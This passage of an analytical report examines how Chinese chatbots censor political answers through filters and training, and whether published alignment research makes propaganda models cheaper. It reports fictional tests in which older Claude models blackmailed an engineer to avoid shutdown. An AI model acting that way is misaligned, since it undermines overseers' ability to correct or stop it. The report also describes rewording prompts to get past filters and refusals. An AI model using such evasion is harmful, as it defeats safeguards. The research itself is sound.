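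Blocks on the answer were much less consistent. Of 349 queries whose answers were blocked at least once, only 29, or about 8 per cent, were blocked in all five runs. (The 349 must count a query separately for each service, since there were only 240 queries.) This is probably mainly because a language model writes a different answer each time, and only some versions contain a forbidden term. DeepSeek's answer to "Who is the leader of China?" almost has to include Xi Jinping's name, and the filter stopped it in at least four of the five runs in each language.

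By the time the filter acted, much of the answer had often reached the user's computer. For DeepSeek and Qwen, the interrupted answers were on average nearly as long as the complete ones, while Kimi's broke off earlier. Baidu sent the whole answer but displayed only part of it, sometimes a word or two. Users of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi could sometimes read the text for a moment before an error message replaced it. If a service blocked a conversation after the web search, it had already sent the list of results too. Some of the study's search results linked to sites inaccessible in mainland China, such as Wikipedia and the New York Times.

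The filters can be crude. When asked in English who leads China, Qwen named Xi Jinping, the country's president, and mentioned his position in the Communist Party, but the filter deleted this answer and showed a content security warning instead. The Party is very unlikely to have objected to this information, so an output block does not prove that the model wrote something politically unacceptable. The researchers also found that simple changes to the wording eventually got an answer to every query that the input or output filters had blocked.

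### What the traffic cannot reveal

Ablove and colleagues deliberately left censorship trained into the models out of their main analysis. When a filter blocks a question before the model answers, researchers can't see what the model would have said. An answer that reaches the screen counts as unblocked even if it repeats the official account or omits deaths. The study therefore measures how often the filters acted, and cannot show that they matter more than training. Other researchers have found that Chinese models refuse political questions more often than foreign models do. Filters cannot explain this difference when the models run without them.

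The study's appendix counts 57 trained refusals, each one of a few stock replies, in roughly 6,000 conversations. DeepSeek gave 36 of them. By comparison, filters intervened 230 times on DeepSeek, 384 times on Kimi and 504 times on Baidu. This comparison understates how often the models would refuse without filters, because a model cannot refuse a question that a filter has already stopped. The trained refusals were also unreliable. Queries that produced them did so in only three of five runs on average.

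Qwen was similarly inconsistent when asked in Simplified Chinese why Qin Gang, a former foreign minister, had lost his job. In one of five runs, it said that Qin had not been dismissed and had left in a normal personnel change. In the other four, it cited the official announcement and reports of an extramarital affair. A reader who saw only the denial would have had no sign of censorship, whereas a filter's error message shows that something is missing. For this reason, Ablove and colleagues think that alignment would be an ideal tool for the Chinese government, but that it was not yet reliable enough to meet the legal requirements.

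The services also change quickly, so the results may be out of date. All five changed between January 2025 and the paper's completion, and Moonshot and Alibaba have since released much newer models. The researchers ran their main tests from the United States and found the same kinds of blocking in checks from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, but they did not test from mainland China. People there may encounter different filters, since WeChat, the country's dominant messaging app, has applied different censorship policies to Chinese and international users.

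### Why companies do not rely on training alone

Trained refusals are inconsistent, which is a serious problem for a company legally required to suppress certain answers. Suppose users ask a chatbot a million forbidden questions a day (an invented figure) and it refuses 95 per cent of them. It still answers 50,000. If a filter catches 95 per cent of those answers, 2,500 get through, provided that the filter and the trained refusals do not tend to miss the same ones. No method makes the number zero, but adding a filter reduces it and costs the company little.

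Training also works less well against users who try to get around it. Bit Wise points out that the standard's tests consist of single questions and answers, and that testers aren't required to try to trick the model. A model could pass by refusing a direct question about Tiananmen Square, then give the information to someone who asks for examples of false foreign reports about it. Keeping forbidden material out of the training data doesn't solve the problem either. Companies cannot remove every objectionable passage from such large collections of text, as Ablove and colleagues note, and even a model trained on clean text can invent a forbidden statement.

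Filters are also quicker to change. When a new scandal or slang term appears, an engineer can add it to a list without changing the model. The standard requires companies to update their keywords at least once a week, and retraining a large model that often would be awkward. It requires a regularly updated keyword filter even for models that run on a user's own device.

Companies may prefer filters for commercial reasons too. In an April 2024 article quoted by Bit Wise, Alibaba asked the government to be more lenient about training data and to rely more on restricting output. Developers already struggle to find enough good data, and strict rules on training data could make models less capable. An output filter leaves the model's knowledge intact and lets the company use the same model for customers who have no interest in politics. Alibaba has an interest in lighter rules, but its request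 indicates which kind of control it found less burdensome.

### How far the filters predate language models

Most of these techniques are much older than chatbots. China blocks foreign websites through a national system called the Great Firewall, and it has also long required Chinese companies to censor their own services. In 2011 researchers described a keyword filter in TOM-Skype, the main version of Skype in China. By 2016 others had shown that WeChat could block a message for combining words that were permitted separately. Chatbot filters now respond to combinations of terms in a similar way. Baidu, ByteDance and Alibaba spent years building censorship systems that combined keywords, algorithms and human reviewers before they released their first public chatbots in August 2023.

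According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2026), AI tools do the first scan but have not replaced human censors. Chinese internet users write in slang and coded language that is hard to recognise without close knowledge of the culture. A state builds that knowledge by employing censors for many years, and foreign alignment research would add very little to it.

Chatbots did require some new engineering. A messaging app's filter checks a finished message, but a chatbot's filter has to check an answer while the model is still writing it, without making the user wait. Ablove and colleagues found partial answers in the traffic, which suggests that companies were not yet doing this very well by 2025.

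Filters can block a chatbot's answer, but they cannot write a persuasive one in its place. A company that wants its chatbot to give the Party's version of events has to write the replies itself, put instructions in the system prompt or train the model. Published alignment methods are therefore likely to help more with propaganda than with simple blocking.

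## What does training add to censorship, and would better alignment methods add more?

Some Chinese models refuse political questions even when they run on a user's own computer, where the company cannot filter their answers. *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct* (Lin, 2024) describes running a small Alibaba model locally and collecting about 95 questions that it reliably refused. Those refusals almost certainly came from training. Other researchers have since measured how often Chinese models refuse, but some accessed the models through the companies' servers, where filters are harder to rule out.

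### How often the models refuse

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. They took the subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked pages of the Chinese-language Wikipedia and events that China had censored on social media. For almost every model, they asked each question in 100 separate conversations. The models are now old, with seven dating from 2023 and the other two, DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2025.

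When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 3 per cent of the time. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu left out the refusals. Baichuan's were the shortest, averaging 172 characters.

The results for accuracy are less clear. Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it lacked the key facts. For example, an answer about Gao Yu had to include the facts that she is a journalist and was arrested. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, but only about 8 per cent of Baichuan's and ChatGLM's were, within the American models' range of 6 to 10 per cent. Some of the false answers look like censorship. One model's answer to a question about internet censorship was that the government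 manages the internet according to law. Another model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist. That could be an ordinary fabrication by a model with little about him in its training data, though earlier censorship may be why there was so little.

A shortage of uncensored Chinese text could also explain some of the refusals. If it explained most of them, a model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. The models did refuse more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The two groups differed much less on 30 less sensitive questions that Pan and Xu examined separately. If weaker technology or general caution had caused the gap between the groups, it would probably have been similar on those questions.

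Pan and Xu conclude that regulation may be an important cause, but say their study does not prove it. ChatGLM, which refused least, was released before the Interim Measures took effect, but its academic origins might explain the difference equally well. Training may not account for every refusal Pan and Xu counted, because they questioned the models through programming interfaces, which companies can also filter.

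### Organising and criticising

In 2013 King, Pan and Roberts found that Chinese censors often left criticism of the government online but removed posts that could help people act together. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested whether language models follow the same pattern. They wrote 216 political requests from the point of view of an ordinary citizen, all for lawful and nonviolent activities. Some asked for help organising collective action, such as a petition or a strike, and others for help with research or writing that the citizen could do alone. Half supported the government and half opposed it. Liu and colleagues set each request in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, changing only the names of the cities and the government.

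The table gives the percentage of English requests that the models refused.

| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Four American models | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Two small open-weight models, one from each country | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 |

Moonshot's Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city. When the request named Chinese cities instead, Kimi refused and pointed the user to official channels.

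Asking for help with organising raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by 27 percentage points, and opposing the government raised it by 15. The models refused 54 per cent of requests to organise in support of the government, but only 42 per cent of requests to criticise it without organising anyone. This resembles the older pattern on social media, although 42 per cent is a high refusal rate for speech that censors there often tolerated. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, three of the four correctly labelled about 95 per cent of this criticism as not mobilising anyone. The developers may have restricted more than the state needed because they were unsure what the regulator would punish. Ordinary safety training could also have made the models more likely to refuse anything that looks sensitive.

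The American models were also more cautious about China, which Chinese regulation of their developers cannot explain. They may have learned to associate Chinese politics with danger from their training text, but the experiment does not settle this. The gap between Chinese and American models was about 18 points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones, but this difference was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when Liu and colleagues left out GPT-4o and Google's Gemini. Changing the place names gives much stronger evidence because it compares each model with itself. It still cannot separate the effects of training from those of filters on the companies' servers, and Liu and colleagues counted blocks by those filters as refusals.

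Safety training can also produce political refusals by accident, since many political prompts contain threats, insults or calls for violence. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these refusals from censorship. They built 3,600 sensitive prompts from censored tweets and from topics censored in China, which they adapted to other countries. They then replaced each prompt with a neutral question asking only whether the model could answer questions about the topic. They counted a refusal as censorship, because the harmful wording was gone.

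Yadav and colleagues tested seven models, all now fairly old, and each refused some neutral questions. GPT-4o refused 37 per cent of the original prompts and 7 per cent of the neutral ones. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 refused 39 per cent and 5 per cent. By this measure, most refusals by both models were reactions to the wording. Meta's small Llama 3.1 had the highest refusal rate on the neutral questions, 27 per cent, but this figure is unreliable because the researchers had to discard 87 per cent of its replies as irrelevant or nonsensical. Refusals made up only about 3 per cent of all its replies.

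The results for two larger models are more useful. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, refused 0.9 per cent of the neutral questions. DeepSeek had further trained a Llama model of the same size to imitate its own R1 model, and that version refused 11.8 per cent. This suggests that a model can pick up political refusals just by learning from another model's answers. Yadav and colleagues did not design the comparison to test this, and the prompts covered several countries, so the extra refusals did not necessarily follow Beijing's line. But if this explanation is right, a censor could pass on restrictions with supervised fine-tuning, the simplest kind of post-training.

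### Censorship without a refusal

Counting refusals misses deflections, which are answers that avoid a request without openly declining it. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese with the Chinese models, 23 per cent of the political answers were deflections, compared with 2 per cent in English. The models sent users to official channels or hedged their help until it was of little use. Asking for organising help still raised refusals by about 29 points. But the gap in refusals between requests about China and requests about foreign countries was about 42 points smaller than in English, and counting deflections as refusals recovered only part of that difference.

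Fewer refusals in Chinese therefore may not mean freer answers. Lin had noticed something similar in the locally run Qwen 2 model, which refused over 80 per cent fewer of the same questions in Chinese than in English. Lin, quoted in Willison (2024), says the Chinese replies varied wildly in tone and could include "indignant nationalist propaganda". Pan and Xu found more refusals in Chinese, so the effect of language probably differs between models.

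English-speaking users can get the more slanted answer. For *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem* (2025), the China Media Project, which researches Chinese media, asked Qwen in three languages whether negative foreign opinion of China threatens the country's security. According to a summary by its sister site Lingua Sinica, the answers in Chinese and Danish openly discussed how the state manages public opinion, while the English answers changed the subject more and resembled statements by China's foreign ministry.

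In a later test, the China Media Project (2026) asked Qwen3 about China's international reputation and forced its written reasoning to begin with a sentence about remembering what its fine-tuning required it to say about China. The model continued with a list of rules, which included keeping the answer positive, focusing on China's achievements and avoiding criticism. Its answer contained nothing negative, although Pew Research Center polling from 2025 shows that foreign views of China are broadly unfavourable. When the researchers substituted the United States, Kenya or Belgium for China, the rules required neutrality instead.

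The forced sentence states that the model has special rules about China, so the model may have generated a plausible list instead of reproducing real instructions. That does not explain as well why its answers differed for the other three countries, because the researchers used the same sentence for all four. The difference is reasonable evidence that Qwen3 favours China, but it does not show whether the developers wrote rules like these or the model learned the attitude from its training text. The China Media Project says it is still testing the method.

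### State media in the training text

A state can influence a model without an alignment method, and even without control over the company that makes it. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched a large public collection of training text for passages that matched newspaper articles scripted by the Chinese government or news from a Party study app. About 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64 per cent, shared long passages with this material, around 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would miss most of them.

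To see whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pre-training of Llama 2, an older open model trained on little Chinese text. They trained separate copies on scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar subjects, or ordinary Chinese web text, and then applied standard post-training in English. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80 per cent of comparisons. The other two kinds of text had a weaker effect in the same direction. The original model answered yes when asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China is a democratic country.

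Commercial models show signs of the same influence. Research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. For questions about Chinese politics, they judged the answer to the question in Chinese more favourable to the government 75 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time for other questions. Larger models did no better. When another language model judged the answers, the figure was 84 per cent for GPT-4o and 88 per cent for Claude Opus. Waight and colleagues also compared 37 countries whose main language few people speak elsewhere. Models tended to be more favourable to a government in its country's language if the press there was less free.

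The comparison between countries is only a correlation, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly what their models were trained on. Still, the experiment with Llama 2 shows that state media can produce the effect, and the collection of training text shows that plenty of it is available for training. This weakens the case against publishing alignment research, at least for slanted answers, because a government that controls its newspapers can already shift what foreign chatbots say, perhaps without intending to. State media probably explains less of the refusals, since Pan and Xu found that the developer's country mattered much more than the language of the question.

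### What a censor would want from better methods

Because an open refusal can send users elsewhere, a censor would often prefer an ordinary-looking answer that leaves out the forbidden facts. Better training could also reduce pointless refusals, which annoy customers. DeepSeek once refused Pan and Xu's request for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

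A propaganda model also has to give the same account each time, in every language, including on subjects its trainers did not foresee. Anybody who asked Qwen about Qin Gang more than once would probably have noticed the contradiction.

Censors would also want restrictions that survive rewording, and the current models seem weak at this. Liu and colleagues used a program to reword requests that the Chinese models had refused in English, and it obtained the requested content in 74.5 per cent of cases. These requests came from a separate set about authoritarian politics, so the figure may differ for banned news or history, and the coding of the answers is preliminary. Arnaud Froger of the press-freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders (RSF) says in RSF's *Controlling information in the age of AI* that Chinese models are "clearly designed to prevent the circumvention of censorship". If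 so, the design does not seem to work very well. Across all the models, those that refused most were not the hardest to get round. Claude and Gemini refused fairly often and resisted rewording much better, which suggests that a developer can make refusals more durable.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to solve a closely related problem, which was making good behaviour carry over to situations that training had not covered. In fictional tests, older Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 conversations in which the AI behaved well in situations like those in the tests. The average rate of misbehaviour on three such tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. It fell to about 3 per cent when the sample answers included more reasoning about ethics and values,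 and to about 1 per cent with more data. However, training so close to the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate, broader audits.

Training worked better on conversations quite different from the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice matched the result of 85 million tokens of test-like conversations, and the model also did better in the broader audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's account of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

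Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. With a large enough collection, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although none of it was designed around the blackmail test. In another experiment, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

A censor could try the same approach with a statement of Party principles, stories about a loyal AI, and sample advice that explains why some subjects threaten public order. If it worked, the model would apply the Party line to questions nobody had listed. This is probably the most plausible way recent alignment research could help a propagandist, because it addresses the main weakness of training on a fixed list of questions.

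A state could use part of this approach without *Teaching Claude Why*. Waight and colleagues changed Llama 2's answers by training it further on documents and then applying ordinary post-training, which is broadly what Kutasov and colleagues did with the constitution. A state with an archive of scripted news already has suitable documents. *Teaching Claude Why* adds evidence about which kinds of text work best, how much a model needs and whether the effect lasts.

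It is also uncertain whether the method would work as well for censorship. Anthropic was teaching a model not to blackmail people, which agrees with most of the material about right and wrong in its training data. A censor has to teach a model to hide or deny events that may appear in thousands of its training documents. The forbidden subjects also change with the news and do not always follow from a principle that anyone could write down, as the fall of a foreign minister shows. Chinese models, however, are trained on a great deal of state media, so their training data would already include the Party's general arguments. Nobody seems to have published a direct test.

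The method was incomplete even for its original purpose. A blackmail rate of 19 per cent is still high, and Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why documents work better than conversations. After the training, the models also gave somewhat different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe. This would worry a censor, because a small change in wording could produce a different account of the same event. The experiments also did not test whether the new behaviour persists when users deliberately reword their questions.

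Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), whose team at Anthropic studies the internal workings of models, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic has good reasons to want this training to succeed, so if it still has this difficulty with its own models, a censor who follows its published papers probably will too. A solution would be more useful to both Anthropic and the censor, so publishing one could help the censor more than the existing papers do.

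A company that only wants a licence does not need such a solution. The Chinese standard's tests are predictable enough that training on similar questions should often let a model pass them, even if it behaves differently outside them. Hundreds of services completed the national filing before *Teaching Claude Why* appeared, so they did not need it.

Companies may also come to need less human expertise to improve their training. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained other models to do better on public tests of ten kinds of alignment failure. Claude found a fix for all ten without making the models less capable. A company could use a similar system to train models to do better on a test of political obedience. Published papers may still have helped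 Claude, since it began by searching the literature, but a system that can try many methods by itself depends less on any one method.

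## How much do open methods, datasets and libraries cut the cost of a propaganda model?

To build a propaganda model, a ministry needs a base model, computing power, political examples to train on, a training method, software to implement it, and staff. Published alignment research provides the method and much of the software, but hardly any of the political examples. The base model can come from a company that releases open weights. The saving from publication therefore depends on the method and software's share of the total cost.

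No state seems to have published what it spent on a propaganda model, so any estimate has to rely on assumptions. The wages, prices and working times in the following example are invented, but the amounts of computing are easier to estimate.

### A worked example

Suppose a ministry downloads an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters and fine-tunes it on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each. That makes 5 million tokens, or 15 million if the training passes over the data three times. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to run the model and four to work out how each parameter should change:

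6 × 8 billion × 15 million ≈ 7 × 10^17 operations

If a modern data-centre chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the job takes half an hour. At a rental price of $3 an hour, it costs $1.50.

The ministry might add DPO, using the original model's own answers as the rejected ones so that nobody has to write them. This adds 80 minutes. DPO takes about 16 operations per parameter for each token of the preferred answer, because the software has to process both answers and also run the starting model on them for comparison.

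For a 70-billion-parameter model, the two stages together take about 16 hours of chip time and cost about $50. Memory is more of an obstacle than speed. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so this model needs over a terabyte and the ministry has to spread it across several chips. Compressing the parameters and training only a small add-on takes less memory. Van Mulders and colleagues did this with Apple's software for their 27-billion-parameter party models, training one add-on for each party, and could then run all the models on consumer hardware.

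These sums are so small that errors in them hardly matter. A hundred trial runs of the smaller model would cost about $550.

Labor costs far more than chips, and most of the money goes to political writing. At ten minutes each, 10,000 answers take about 1,700 hours, or ten months for one full-time writer. At $20 an hour, that is $33,000, roughly 6,000 times the cost of the chips. An engineer who earns $60 an hour and spends two weeks on the project adds $4,800. The total is about $38,000 for the smaller model, and about $43,000 for the larger one if the engineer needs four weeks.

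Published alignment methods also do little to reduce the computing needed to run a popular chatbot. A million answers of the same length would take the smaller model about 8 × 10^18 operations, so giving that many each day would take eleven times as much computing per day as the supervised fine-tuning took in total.

### Who writes the political answers?

A language model can do much of the writing. Van Mulders and colleagues split each party's manifesto into passages and gave them to Google's Gemma 3. For every policy in a passage, Gemma wrote a question that a citizen might ask, an answer in the party's voice and an answer to reject. A ministry could do the same with speeches and editorials. If an official spent one minute checking each example, the human work would fall from 1,700 hours to about 170, and the project would cost about $8,000. The $30,000 saving would come from using an open-weight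 model and the state's own archive.

One minute may be too little, though. Van Mulders and colleagues also had their models look up manifesto passages during the negotiations to keep them to party policy, but about 22 per cent of the policy points they traced in the simulated agreements had no basis in the manifestos or the parties' opening statements. Many of these were budgets, percentages and deadlines, such as a promise to spend 1.15 per cent of national income on education. Models probably invent more over several rounds of bargaining than when they answer simple questions. But a ministry would not want its chatbot to announce a nonexistent subsidy, so somebody would have to check its answers.

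Limited evidence on staffing in China suggests that real projects use more labour than the example. According to Yu, DeepSeek set up a group of twenty people to write test cases for its safety work, with varied wording so that users could not easily trick the model. Twenty full-time employees would work 1,700 hours in just over two weeks. The group covered every kind of safety, so only part of its work was political.

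Some political answers may not need training. RSF put more than 100 prompts to three Chinese chatbots and found that replies about human rights and the political system were almost identical each time. DeepSeek twice gave nearly the same answer about why Zhang Zhan, a journalist who reported from Wuhan during the COVID-19 outbreak, was in prison, and neither answer named her. RSF thought such replies seemed to come from an official database. A model trained heavily on a few approved answers could behave the same way, so the test does not show how the companies produced these replies. If they use a database, a program only has to match the question to a stored reply, and alignment research saves them nothing on those questions.

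It is also unclear whether 10,000 examples would be enough. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on limited data effectively shifted a model's ideology. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) describes mixed results from political steering, both by fine-tuning and by changing a model's internal activations. A ministry that needed twice as many examples would pay twice as much to have them written or checked, and a few dollars more for computing.

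### Removing one input at a time

If nobody had published a training library, the engineer would have to write the post-training code but could still use general software for building neural networks. For the smaller model, this would probably take an extra month and cost about $10,000. For the larger model, the code must also divide the work among several chips, which might take six months and cost $60,000. These estimates assume that every suitable library has disappeared, including the Chinese-made ones, because the ministry would use any that remained.

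If the libraries existed but nobody had published preference training, the ministry could still use supervised fine-tuning, and anybody who can train a base model already knows most of what that requires. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) describes using supervised fine-tuning to make identical models produce conservative or liberal text. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a reward model adjusted to favour one political side chooses among several answers to each question, and the chatbot is then trained on the chosen answers with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, without DPO or reinforcement learning.

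Without DPO, the results might be worse. Van Mulders and colleagues added it because they expected it to help, but they did not test how much each component contributes. If no preference training method had been published, a ministry that insisted on using one would have to invent it. That work would cost $180,000 if it took three engineers half a year.

Finally, suppose there are no open weights and the ministry has to pre-train its own model. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) lists the computing used to train many models. Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters took about 7.5 × 10^23 operations, and Llama 3 with 70 billion took 6.3 × 10^24. At the speed and price assumed above, training them would cost $1.6 million and $13 million, not counting failed runs, data collection or salaries. Each took about a million times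 as much computing as supervised fine-tuning of a model of the same size, because Meta trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens and the ministry would fine-tune on 15 million.

| | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost with everything available | $38,000 | $43,000 |
| Extra cost without open libraries | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| Extra cost without published preference training | $0 to $180,000 | $0 to $180,000 |
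| Extra cost without open weights | $1.6 million | $13 million |

Losing the open weights raises the cost most, by a wide margin, but the cost of inventing preference training is the least certain figure. For the smaller model, it would equal the cost of pre-training if the work took about 13 engineer-years. Developing RLHF probably took more work than that in total, spread over several years, although a ministry that had seen ChatGPT would know the goal was achievable. Withholding the entire literature on preference training might therefore raise a ministry's costs as much as withholding small open models.

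A ministry with no open weights could also settle for a weaker model. Alibaba's Qwen1.5 with 1.8 billion parameters took about 2.6 × 10^22 operations to train, which would cost about $54,000. It would write less well and probably persuade fewer people. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models of different sizes the same conversational training, each tenfold increase in pre-training computing made them about 1.8 percentage points more persuasive. On that trend, the small Qwen would be about 2.7 points less persuasive than the 8-billion-parameter Llama, whose total effect was about 6 points.

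Companies often release a chat version of an open-weight model, which has already been through post-training. A ministry that downloads it gets the benefit of the company's alignment methods, including any secret ones, without having to understand them. Because the table removes only one input at a time, it overstates the effect of withholding papers about these methods while such models are available.

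### What general preference datasets supply

In 2022, Anthropic released its helpful-harmless data, one of the best-known public preference datasets. It contains more than 160,000 pairs of answers in English, and for each pair a person chose the more helpful or the less harmful answer. A reward model trained on these choices learns to favour answers that are clear, follow instructions and politely decline dangerous requests.

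Without the dataset, a censor would have to pay for its 160,000 comparisons. At two minutes each, they would take about 5,300 hours, three times as long as writing the political answers in the example. But the dataset saves the censor this work only when starting from a base model. A censor who downloads a chat version already has a model that can hold a conversation, and may not need the dataset.

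The dataset contains no political line, and it might push the model away from the censor's. *Navigating the digital spectrum* reports that large chat models tend to lean towards the libertarian left, and that the usual explanation is the Western liberal values of the people who compare answers. A reward model trained on such comparisons could score a frank answer about a massacre above an evasive one. The censor would then need enough political examples to outweigh that preference.

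Hackenburg and colleagues also supplied conversational ability and political positions separately. They turned base models into chatbots by fine-tuning them on 100,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset of general dialogue. They then used separate instructions to specify which political position each model should argue for.

### When the model has to change minds

A model can repeat the official account more easily than it can get people to believe it. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, and Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much the conversations changed participants' opinions relative to a control group.

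Of two kinds of post-training tried on open models, supervised fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no significant difference. Using a reward model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds, worked better. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. This raised the persuasive effect of the 8-billion-parameter Llama from about 6 points to 9, which matched or exceeded that of a much larger model, a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

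Gaining those 3 points would be expensive. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so 56,283 of them took about 8,400 hours of participants' time, five times the writing time in the example. Producing 12 replies for each one sent also multiplies the cost of running the chatbot. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained through OpenAI's commercial service, so a ministry limited to open models would need a substitute.

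A much cheaper way to get a similar improvement was to tell the models to concentrate on facts and evidence. This made them 27 per cent more persuasive than just telling them to be as persuasive as possible, a gain of about 2.3 points. At least the most persuasive models also made more false claims as a result, but a propagandist might not mind.

Publishing these results probably helps propagandists somewhat. They can learn to write a better prompt and skip the fine-tuning without testing tens of thousands of participants themselves. The gain may be smaller outside the experiment, where people aren't paid to discuss politics with a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear how many would do so voluntarily.

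Many propagandists will not need to train a model. Before Ghana's presidential election in December 2024, a network of automated accounts promoted the governing party with messages written by ChatGPT, according to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025), which cites disclosures by OpenAI. For short posts like these, a subscription to someone else's chatbot is the cheapest alternative to a propaganda model. OpenAI can close the accounts it discovers, which gives a state some reason to run its own model.

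### Do states with weaker AI industries gain more?

Even the $180,000 for inventing preference training is trivial for a country with large AI laboratories. A country with few machine-learning researchers might be unable to invent it however much it spent, so a published recipe could determine whether the state gets a propaganda model of its own. This is the best reason to expect more uplift in weaker states.

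But a weak state can also use system prompts, keyword filters and bans on foreign chatbots, which don't require research. It can also buy the technology it needs. Freedom House reports that many governments' "sovereign AI" projects, which aim to give a state control over its own AI, rely on American or Chinese companies for chips, cloud computing and other support. Governments have bought censorship technology before. Leaked documents confirm that a Chinese company exported the technology behind the Great Firewall to countries including Myanmar, and Pakistan has installed Chinese equipment for blocking websites.

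Published methods probably most help states whose engineers can follow them but could not easily have invented them, and that have a reason not to depend on a foreign supplier. Even these states would gain more from open weights, since they could least afford the $1.6 million or $13 million for pre-training.

### Russia, Belarus, Vietnam and Iran

Freedom House's latest annual report, *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), contains little about state-aligned chatbots. It mentions concerns that AI models can reinforce censorship in Russia and China but gives no details of how. It covers 38 countries, compared with 72 the year before. The 2025 edition has more on particular countries and is also Ball and Hackemann's source for the countries they list.

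Freedom House found that Vietnam's AI rules require chatbots to follow the Communist Party's line on sensitive subjects. Investment in AI grew rapidly there in 2025, and a Politburo member described it as a way to affirm the country's "historical sovereignty" in the digital realm. This is good evidence that the government wants compliant chatbots, but Freedom House does not explain how Vietnamese companies make them comply or whether they use published alignment methods.

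In June 2025, Russia and Belarus announced a joint plan to develop AI built on "fundamental and traditional values". Both governments use similar language to justify cutting their citizens off from foreign websites. Freedom House describes the plan but not how the AI would be trained.

Russia already has its own chatbots. The Lithuanian outlet Res Publica reports that Alice, the assistant from the technology company Yandex, replaces some answers with a stock reply that "it's better to stay silent." That sounds more like an external filter than training. Res Publica also cites an audit of 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models by Ghent University researchers, who found the most political censorship in YandexGPT and in GigaChat, made by Sberbank, Russia's largest bank.

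Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence* similarly reports that the two Russian models consistently evaded political questions in tests. The centre campaigns for Ukraine, so its description of Russian policy deserves some caution, but the Ghent result supports it. Neither source traces the censorship to a published method. Yandex and Sberbank very probably use published post-training techniques, as nearly every chatbot developer does, but they would also need them to build an uncensored chatbot. If the Ghent audit is right, Russia has achieved stricter censorship than China with a smaller AI industry, which suggests that strictness depends more on what the owners want than on advanced research.

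Iran's vice president for science announced a national AI platform in March 2025 as part of a "war of chips and algorithms". A senior scientist on the project said it would work even if the country lost its connection to the global internet. In January 2026 the authorities shut down the internet almost completely for 20 days, and from February most Iranians had no internet access for about 88 days. A domestic chatbot that kept working during a shutdown would have no foreign competition. Open weights would help such a project, because a downloaded model can run without a connection to its maker. Freedom House does not report which model Iran uses, how its engineers train it or what political content it produces.

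Ball and Hackemann's list also includes Thailand, but the evidence there is weaker. A Thai government agency released a model called Pathumma in early 2025 and said it was trained to understand Thai culture. Thailand heavily censors criticism of the monarchy, and Freedom House warns that projects like this could confuse local culture with state censorship, though it does not report that Pathumma does so.

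### Chinese state projects and Llama

The most obvious example of a state-built propaganda model is the chatbot that China's internet regulator planned in May 2024, with Xi Jinping's political philosophy among its guidelines. Ball and Hackemann, relying on press reports, treat it as a case of post-training. But developers can put a political text into a chatbot by fine-tuning the model on it, including it in the pre-training data or having the program look up relevant passages before each answer, as Van Mulders and colleagues did with the manifestos. The public evidence shows where the political content came from, but not that the regulator used a published alignment method.

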